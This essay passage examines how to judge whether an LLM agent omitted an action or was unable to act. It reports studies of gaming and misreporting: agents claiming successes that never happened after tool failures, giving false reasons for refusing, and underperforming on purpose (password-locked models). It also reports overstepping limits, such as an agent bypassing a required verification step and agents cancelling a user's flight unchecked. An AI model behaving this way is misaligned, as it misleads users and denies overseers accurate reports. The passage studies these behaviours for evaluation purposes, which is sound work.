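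Agents also report successes that did not happen. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in an email that a handbook was attached when it had attached nothing. Another agent claimed to see a page of reservation details without taking the snapshot it needed to view the page. It then created two calendar events from the supposed reservation and told the user the booking was complete.

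Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, measured how common such reports are. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed in a way the model could see, for example because a web page did not load, an attachment was missing or the system denied permission. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people scored the resulting 3,600 answers.

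| Instructions | Claimed a success that had not happened | Gave a useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose what failed and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The false reports were concentrated in tasks that put pressure on the model. For the first three models tested, the rate under the plain instructions was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, substantial when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, and close to zero in the other tasks. So most of these models could report a failure honestly, and usually did unless they were pushed not to. Zhu and colleagues did not include tasks where the tools worked, so the results don't show whether the four-field form also leads models to report failures that never happened.

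Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied failures that are harder to recognise. Each of their 1,024 questions asked for a value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. The model had to call the tool, but every call returned the same unusable result, even on retries. In the main analysis of 688 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer 14.1% of the time under a typical operator's prompt. The rate was zero when the tool returned an explicit error and 45.3% when it reported success but had blacked out the value.

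Moore's account of tests helps to explain this. An agent can learn a hidden fact from an action only if it knows that it performed the action, observes the result and knows how the result depends on the hidden fact. Calling a tool tests whether the tool works. An error message makes the last condition easy to meet. A success code attached to a useless value makes it much harder, because the model has to disregard the code and judge the value. But the model had evidence of the failure in both cases, and most answers were still honest.

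Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if the model states a value that the tool did not supply, or if it declines and gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the tool exists for that purpose. False claims of inability were rare, making up about 1.7% of answers under a neutral prompt and one of the 688 under the operator's prompt. Because they do occur, an agent's statement that it had no access is not enough to establish that it lacked the opportunity to act.

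Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before answering. They also checked the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. If an omission requires an unmet expectation, then an agent that was never told to report failures omits something only if the expectation has another source, such as what any user would reasonably want to know.

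Judges can disagree about what an agent did after a failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges sorted behaviour into categories with an agreement of 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.91 when they only compared the agent's answer with the true one. An investigator is probably safer comparing the agent's report with what the tools returned than asking a judge whether the agent "gave up" or "covered up".

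### What the agent could still have done

An agent that has no opportunity to do one thing can often still do another. On night (a), the agent could not message the engineer, but if it had read the log correctly, it could have written in its final report that a disk had failed and that it had no way to alert anyone. Writing this needs no tool, just as a referral to a helpline needed none in Raine v. OpenAI.

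The ability and opportunity conditions therefore apply to each act separately. The agent on night (a) did not omit to send the message, but it may have omitted to report that it couldn't send it. Whether the missing report matters depends on who reads the reports and when. If staff read them at eight in the morning, an honest report would have shortened the outage without waking anyone. If nobody reads them, the agent could have written that the disk had failed but could not have informed anyone that way.

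For each of their tasks, Zhu and colleagues recorded in advance what evidence an honest claim of success would need, a step that might repair the problem, and what useful help was still possible. If an attachment is missing, for instance, the model cannot summarise it, but it can ask the user to upload it again or give advice that does not depend on its contents. An investigator could use a similar list to compare what an agent did with what it could still have done.

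When an agent can't act, its best remaining option is sometimes to ask for help. If the operators have withheld permission, it can request it, and if a key has expired, it can tell someone who can renew it. Failing to ask doesn't by itself count as omitting the action that was forbidden or blocked. But if a request would have been granted in time, failing to ask is close to failing to act, as when someone never makes a call because they didn't look up the number.

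Workarounds are harder to judge. The UniACE instructions allow a valid workaround with the remaining tools, so an agent that emails the engineer when the messaging tool is missing would pass. Liu and colleagues, however, count it as a failure when Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to bypass a verification step that the task required. These judgements are compatible because the messaging tool is just a means of reaching the engineer, while the verification step is a safeguard, and bypassing it defeats its purpose. The agent could use a workaround in both cases, but it can be faulted for not doing so only in the first.

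### An agent that uses up its own chance to act

Suppose the operators limit each run to 50,000 tokens, and a call to the messaging tool takes 150. The agent writes a long analysis of the healthy disks and reaches the failed one with 100 tokens left. At that moment, no output it could still produce would send the message. If we apply the substitution test from the start of the run instead, many outputs would have sent it, such as a short alert followed by a much briefer analysis.

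It is better to judge the agent's opportunity from the start of the run. The agent wrote the text that used up the tokens, so the own-output rule does not excuse it. The case resembles Planted Sharks, except that the agent did not use up its budget in order to prevent an alert. If the log had been so long that reading as far as the error took the whole budget, the agent would have lacked the opportunity from the start, and the operators' limit would be to blame.

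Moore's condition also matters here. If the scaffolding never shows the agent how many tokens remain, the agent is like the stranger at the safe, because some way of dividing the budget would work but the agent does not know which. This excuse is fairly weak, though, because one plan works for almost any budget. The agent can look for errors first and send each alert as soon as it finds one.

Liu and colleagues found a more serious version of the problem in travel bookings. Asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat was available. They correctly told the user that the rebooking had failed, but the user now had no flight. The agents could not have booked a suitable seat, but they could have checked for one before cancelling and kept the original booking when they found none. They therefore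 omitted to check for a seat, and lost the user's flight as a result, but they did not omit to book one.

Agents often skip such checks, even when nothing stops them. *MANTRA* (2026) tested whether agents follow written procedures, and in 58% of all failed checks the agent never made a required call. Many of the agents tended to change something without first looking up the information the procedure required.

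The budget may also have run out before the run began. If all of a company's runs draw on one monthly allowance and the agent spent most of it in the first week, then no output on the night of the disk failure would have sent the message, even at the start of the run. Whether the agent caused this depends on whether we count the earlier runs as its own. With no memory connecting the runs, the model that night had no information about the earlier spending and could not have prevented it. The people who set up the shared allowance could have reserved part of it for alerts.

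## Telling an inability from an ability that was not used

The monitoring example gave the explanation for each of the six nights. A real investigator starts with only an unsent message and has to find out whether the agent was unable to send it or had an ability that it did not use. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the way someone expresses that capacity on a particular occasion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and points out that one failure does not prove that a capacity is absent, any more than one success proves that it is present.

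Failures that look alike can also need different remedies. According to *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a language model may fail at a social science task because it is too weak, because its training to behave acceptably gets in the way, or because the researcher wrote a poor prompt.

An investigator could take these steps in order:

1. Check from the log that the agent had the opportunity to act.
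2. Rerun the night under the same conditions.
3. Change only details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the server's name.
4. Improve the prompt or the tools.
5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples.
6. Examine the model's internal states.

From the second step to the fifth, the tests move further from the conditions of the night in question. An early success is therefore better evidence than a late one of what the agent could have done that night. A failure points more strongly to a real inability if it persists through the later steps. Examining internal states comes last because few investigators have access to them and the results are hard to interpret.

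The four views of omission accept different parts of this evidence.

| Step | Ability and opportunity required | Unmet expectation is enough | Depends on what one holds fixed | Only people omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Yes | Yes, and often sufficient | Yes | Yes, for what staff failed to supply |
| Same conditions | Yes | Only if the expectation includes a success rate | Yes, unless one fixes the random seed | Yes, for what earlier tests would have revealed |
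| Irrelevant changes | Yes | Only if the expectation includes a success rate | Only if those details may vary | Yes, for what earlier tests would have revealed |
| Prompt or tools | For general ability only | No | Only if the prompt or tools may vary | Yes, for what the operators could have changed |
| Fine-tuning | Indirectly | No | No, if one fixes the trained network | Yes, for what the developer could have trained |
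| Internal states | As support | No | As support | As a guide to the fault |

### What the log can settle

An investigator can check the log to see whether the messaging tool was on the model's list, whether the tool's key worked, and whether the run had time and tokens left. If no output could have sent the message, the investigator can stop asking whether the agent omitted to send it and ask what else the agent could have done. This is often true even for an investigator who thinks an unmet expectation is enough for an omission.

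The log also shows whether the run produced an answer at all. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) counts outputs without a usable answer separately from wrong answers. Under the same limit on output length, three Qwen models gave no usable answer in 52 of 450 outputs on a maths benchmark, but in none of 450 on another benchmark. Two DeepSeek models gave no usable answer in 7 of 300 outputs on the maths benchmark. If the monitoring agent's run stops halfway through an analysis, the investigator learns something about the agent's token limit or wordiness, but little about whether it can read a log.

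### Rerunning the night

A test has what Harding and Sharadin call ecological validity if it resembles the conditions in which the system will have to use its ability. The investigator should therefore use the actual log, the same settings and the same version of the model, though the vendor may have replaced that version since. The investigator will probably also need a dummy messaging service so that the reruns don't wake the engineer, although this slightly changes the original conditions.

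Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able system sends the alert 90% of the time and an unable one 5% of the time. Before the failure, the investigator considers the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is able after one failure is:

P(able | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

Each success in a rerun then multiplies the odds that the system is able by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.

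| Successful reruns, with no further failures | Chance that the system is able |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 65.5% |
| 2 | 97.2% |
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.9995% |

After one failure, there is about a 10% chance that the system is able, and five successes in five reruns make its ability nearly certain. This calculation assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent. If the scaffolding uses the same random seed for all five reruns, the system may produce the same text five times. The five successes then count as one, and the chance rises only to 65.5%.

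The calculation also assumes that the system is one of the two kinds described. In version (e), the agent failed on the night and then succeeded in three of ten reruns. The calculation would put the chance that it is able at about 0.01%. But an unable system that succeeds 5% of the time would have exactly three successes in ten reruns only about 1% of the time, so neither description fits. The investigator should conclude that the agent succeeds roughly a third of the time and then decide whether that is enough.

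The assumption that conditions have not changed matters most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something relevant changed between the night and the reruns, for example because the vendor had switched to a cheaper model that night. Suppose also that, if there was a change, the reruns give no information about the system that ran on the night, and the system in the reruns is equally likely to be able or unable. One failure followed by five successes is then evidence of a change, and raises the probability of one from 10% to about 37%. The chance that the system was able on the night falls from near certainty to about 67%. After a few reruns, an investigator would learn more by checking that the model, settings and log are the same than by doing more reruns.

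### Omission or chance error

If the checks and reruns show that the agent was able to send the message, the original failure may have been only an occasional one. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten still fails one time in ten. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) recommends measuring how often a model fails instead of declaring it defective after a single mistake.

A chance error can still be an omission, because describing how a failure to act came about doesn't rule out attributing it to an agent. Nothing in particular may have caused the man to forget the milk that evening, but in Clarke's view he could have remembered it.

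Where the error occurred matters more. If the model called the messaging tool but random sampling put a wrong digit in the engineer's phone number, the agent tried to send the message and failed, like the man at the liquor cabinet. In version (f), the chance error occurred earlier, when the model read the log, so the model never called the tool. If an omission requires ability and opportunity, the agent plausibly omitted to send the message because of that error. Someone who thinks that only people omit would ask who decided to accept a disk alarm that could fail one time in ten.

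### Changing what should make no difference

Five successes with the same log show that the agent can handle that log, but they may depend on an incidental detail of the log's wording. To check this, the investigator can change the date format or the server's name and see whether the alert still appears. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying also uses such changes.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model to give stable answers to paired questions before it counts as competent. One of its tasks uses chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. As the chains grew from length 4 to 1,024, GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 98.3% to 73.1%. On the longest chains, it answered both questions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs, and in about a third of pairs it got only one right. Stability alone does not establish competence, since a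 weak model can give the same wrong answer to both questions.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were at least 94% accurate on shorter chains, up to a length of 128. A monitoring agent could similarly be reliable only with short logs. If the log on the night of the failure was long, the agent's successes with short logs would be poor evidence that it could have read that one.

Sometimes a model fails on the original input but succeeds after a tester makes a trivial change. The cause may be how the software splits the text into tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses failures with the letters of the word "strawberry", which a model may receive as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". Because the model has no direct access to the letters, the failure is more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. If tokenization made an error code in the log hard to read, the agent was like Kevin, the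 vase expert, working in poor light, and its failure would not show that it lacks the ability to read logs.

### Giving the model more help

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot remember everything it involves. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for similar effects in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one in each of four areas.

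In one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The more demanding test required the model to write an answer, while the less demanding one compared the probabilities it gave to the correct and tempting answers. For grammar, Hu and Frank either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave a higher probability.

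Models generally scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the gap was usually larger for smaller models, though its relationship with size was not statistically significant in the problems with tempting answers. The gap also shrank during one model's training. These models are small by current standards, so the gaps may differ in size in newer systems, but later work supports the general point. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on tests of whether a model can track someone's false beliefs. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different answers.

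To test the monitoring agent this way, an investigator could show the model the log and compare the probabilities it assigns to "a disk has failed" and "all disks are healthy". If the first is much more probable, the model can extract the information from the log, and the failure is probably in how it writes reports or uses tools. If the first is only slightly more probable, the model has some relevant knowledge but hardly a reliable ability.

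In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but may not put a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this definition makes it hard to prove that a model *lacks* a capability, because there may be a good prompt that nobody has found. Twenty failed prompts are better evidence of inability than one, but they do not rule out that another prompt would work.

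Another way to help is to take over part of the job and see whether the failure remains. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) used this method with groups of agents that needed information from one another and could share it without any loss to themselves. When software made every necessary request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini still completed less than 20% of the tasks that perfect play would have, which the study classes as a failure of cooperation. GPT-4.1-mini reached less than 30% even when software guaranteed an answer to every request, so it also lacked some of the competence the job required.

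The monitoring agent's job can be split in a similar way, into reading the log and sending a message. The investigator could tell the model directly that a disk has failed and see whether it sends a message. If it does, the problem is in how it reads the log. If the model has a working tool and a clear instruction but still sends nothing, the investigator has to find out why it does not call the tool, and explaining the error codes better would not help.

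### When training reveals an ability and when it creates one

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models without the password.

In tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test required a few hundred examples. Training on one recognisable subset of problems also restored performance on others. Poor demonstrations were less effective, however many the model received. When testers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, rewarding those answers still recovered most of the performance in many cases.

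If a man seems to know no Finnish and then speaks it fluently after hearing one sentence, we conclude that he already knew the language. Rapid improvement after one demonstration is similar evidence that a model already had an ability. But Greenblatt and colleagues knew that the ability was there because they had hidden it themselves. An investigator who fine-tunes the monitoring agent does not know this, and the training may teach the agent a new ability.

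Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns during fine-tuning. They start from the observation that a hidden ability and an absent one can look the same before training. For each example i, let ℓᵢ be the model's loss just before it trains on that example. The loss is smaller when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Let L be the trained model's average loss on new examples. For n examples, the excess description length is:

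EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models are trained to detect whether a log contains a disk failure, and both start by guessing, which gives a loss of one bit per log. After training on 500 logs, both have a loss of 0.1 bits, which means they give the correct answer a probability of about 93%. One model reached this level after a single example, so its EDL is 0.9 bits. The other improved steadily over all 500 examples, so its EDL is about 225 bits. Both end up equally good, but the second absorbed far more information from the training data, which suggests that the training taught it the task.

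How much training a model needs to succeed at a task is more informative than whether it eventually succeeds, but the measure needs careful interpretation. A model may improve quickly at first because it is learning the format of the answers rather than the task. The result also depends on the training method, and this paper develops the theory mainly with toy examples.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether the original model could already produce the behaviour within a practical number of attempts. If it could, and training only makes the behaviour more frequent, the training has *elicited* a capability. If the model can do so only after training, the training has *created* one. The main evidence that a rare behaviour was elicited is that the original model sometimes produces it when testers let it try many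 times.

They show how training that rewards good outputs, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, can make a rare output common. Let p be the original probability of an output, q its probability after training, R its reward, and β the strength of the pressure to stay close to the original model. For an alert (a) and silence (s), the best solution to this training problem satisfies:

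log(qₐ / qₛ) = log(pₐ / pₛ) + (Rₐ − Rₛ) / β

If the agent chooses only between an alert and silence, raising the probability of an alert from 5% to 90% multiplies the odds by 171, so the last term has to be about 5.1. Training could therefore turn the unable system in the worked example into the able one just by increasing the frequency of a behaviour it already produces.

If a task takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the task only once in 100,000 attempts. Training that rewards only complete successes would hardly ever have one to reward. Li and Liu think that learning such a task requires something else, such as a search that preserves partial solutions, rewards for useful steps, or new information from tools.

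But an elicited capability need not be the kind of ability an omission requires. The model had a 5% chance of successfully sending an alert. By Li and Liu's standard it was able to send one, but the model fails von Wright's test, which requires success on most occasions, and almost nobody would rely on such an agent. Even a well-developed hidden ability may have been unavailable under the operators' prompt, just as Greenblatt and colleagues' models performed badly without the password. Fine-tuning also changes the trained network, which is held fixed under all three rules for what to hold fixed. The elicitation result is more directly relevant to the people who built and ran the agent. If one demonstration would have fixed the problem, they may have omitted to provide it.

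Models can also underperform on purpose, and detecting this remains unreliable, with methods that *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes as underdeveloped.

### Looking inside the model

Harding and Sharadin allow that a test of ability can examine what a model represents while it processes an input, as well as what it writes. On night (d), the model wrote that the disks were healthy. If its internal states at that moment distinguished this log from a healthy night's log, the information about the failure had at least reached the model, and the misreading would look more like an unused competence. If its internal states were the same for both logs, it had no such information to use.

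This evidence is easy to overinterpret. Investigators often train a small classifier to detect such information in a model's internal states, and some of the interpretation of the log may come from the classifier rather than the model. Information can also be present without affecting what the model writes. Investigators could run a more convincing test by changing the relevant internal state and checking whether an alert appears, but this would not show whether the model could have made that change without help.

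Limited access to a model can also make it hard to tell an inability from an unused ability. Hu and Frank needed only token probabilities for their comparisons, but they still excluded commercial models whose developers did not release those probabilities. The company in the monitoring example would probably have to ask the vendor, which has an interest in the result, to examine the model.

### What the agent says about itself

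An agent that writes "I can't send messages" may mean that it has no messaging tool, that it doesn't know how to use one, or that a rule forbids it. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted about 8,650 refusals from public datasets into 16 categories based on such reasons. Many of the refusals came from conversations with older chatbots. The "cannot" refusals include those in which the model says it lacks a skill and those in which it says it lacks access to something external, such as a service it has no way to call. "Cannot" therefore covers both missing ability and missing opportunity. In the "should not" refusals, the model cites the law, privacy or the developer's instructions.

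The two kinds of refusal can overlap. A model that cannot make images may refuse to draw an obscene one because it lacks the ability or because the image is obscene. Ordinary language makes the two harder to tell apart, and even von Recum and colleagues describe a refusal on legal grounds as the model "not being able to" carry out the instruction.

People often disagree about what reason is given in a refusal. When four people independently labelled 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used four or more categories between them. Agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 out of a possible 1. Many of the refusals contained no clear reason. The sample deliberately included unusual cases, so agreement about ordinary refusals is probably higher. But even perfect agreement would establish only the stated reason, which may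 be false, as when Sethi and colleagues' models denied having access they had.

An investigator could instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models generally did not predict this any better, although Claude models appeared to be improving.

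In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learnt from its results to accept only about half of the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn almost nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

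A third experiment asked ten models to update their estimates while working on longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at predicting success after finishing than at the start. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. If the monitoring agent is similarly overconfident, it may not ask for help with a log it is about to misread. In von Wright's stronger senses of "forbear", an agent forbears only what he knows he can do, and a high estimate from a model that is usually overconfident is poor evidence that it knows this.

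When a model writes "I can't", that alone does not show whether it lacked an ability or had one it didn't use. Because models tend to overestimate themselves, an admission of inability would carry extra weight if it came from an honest estimate of success. But "I can't" is also a stock phrase in the refusals that models learn from, and a model may write it because similar requests often receive that reply. The statement can also be true, as when an agent with no messaging tool says it can't send a message.

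Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unable agents write "I can't" in 30% of cases and able agents in 10%. If the agent was equally likely to be able or unable beforehand, the statement raises the probability that it is unable from 50% to 75%. One successful rerun of the kind in the worked example would then lower that probability to about 14%.

An agent questioned after a failure has no memory of it unless something connects the new run to the original one. Without that connection, its answer is a prediction or an explanation based on whatever the investigator puts in the prompt, and a differently worded question may produce a different answer. The investigator would do better to give the agent the log again than to question it.
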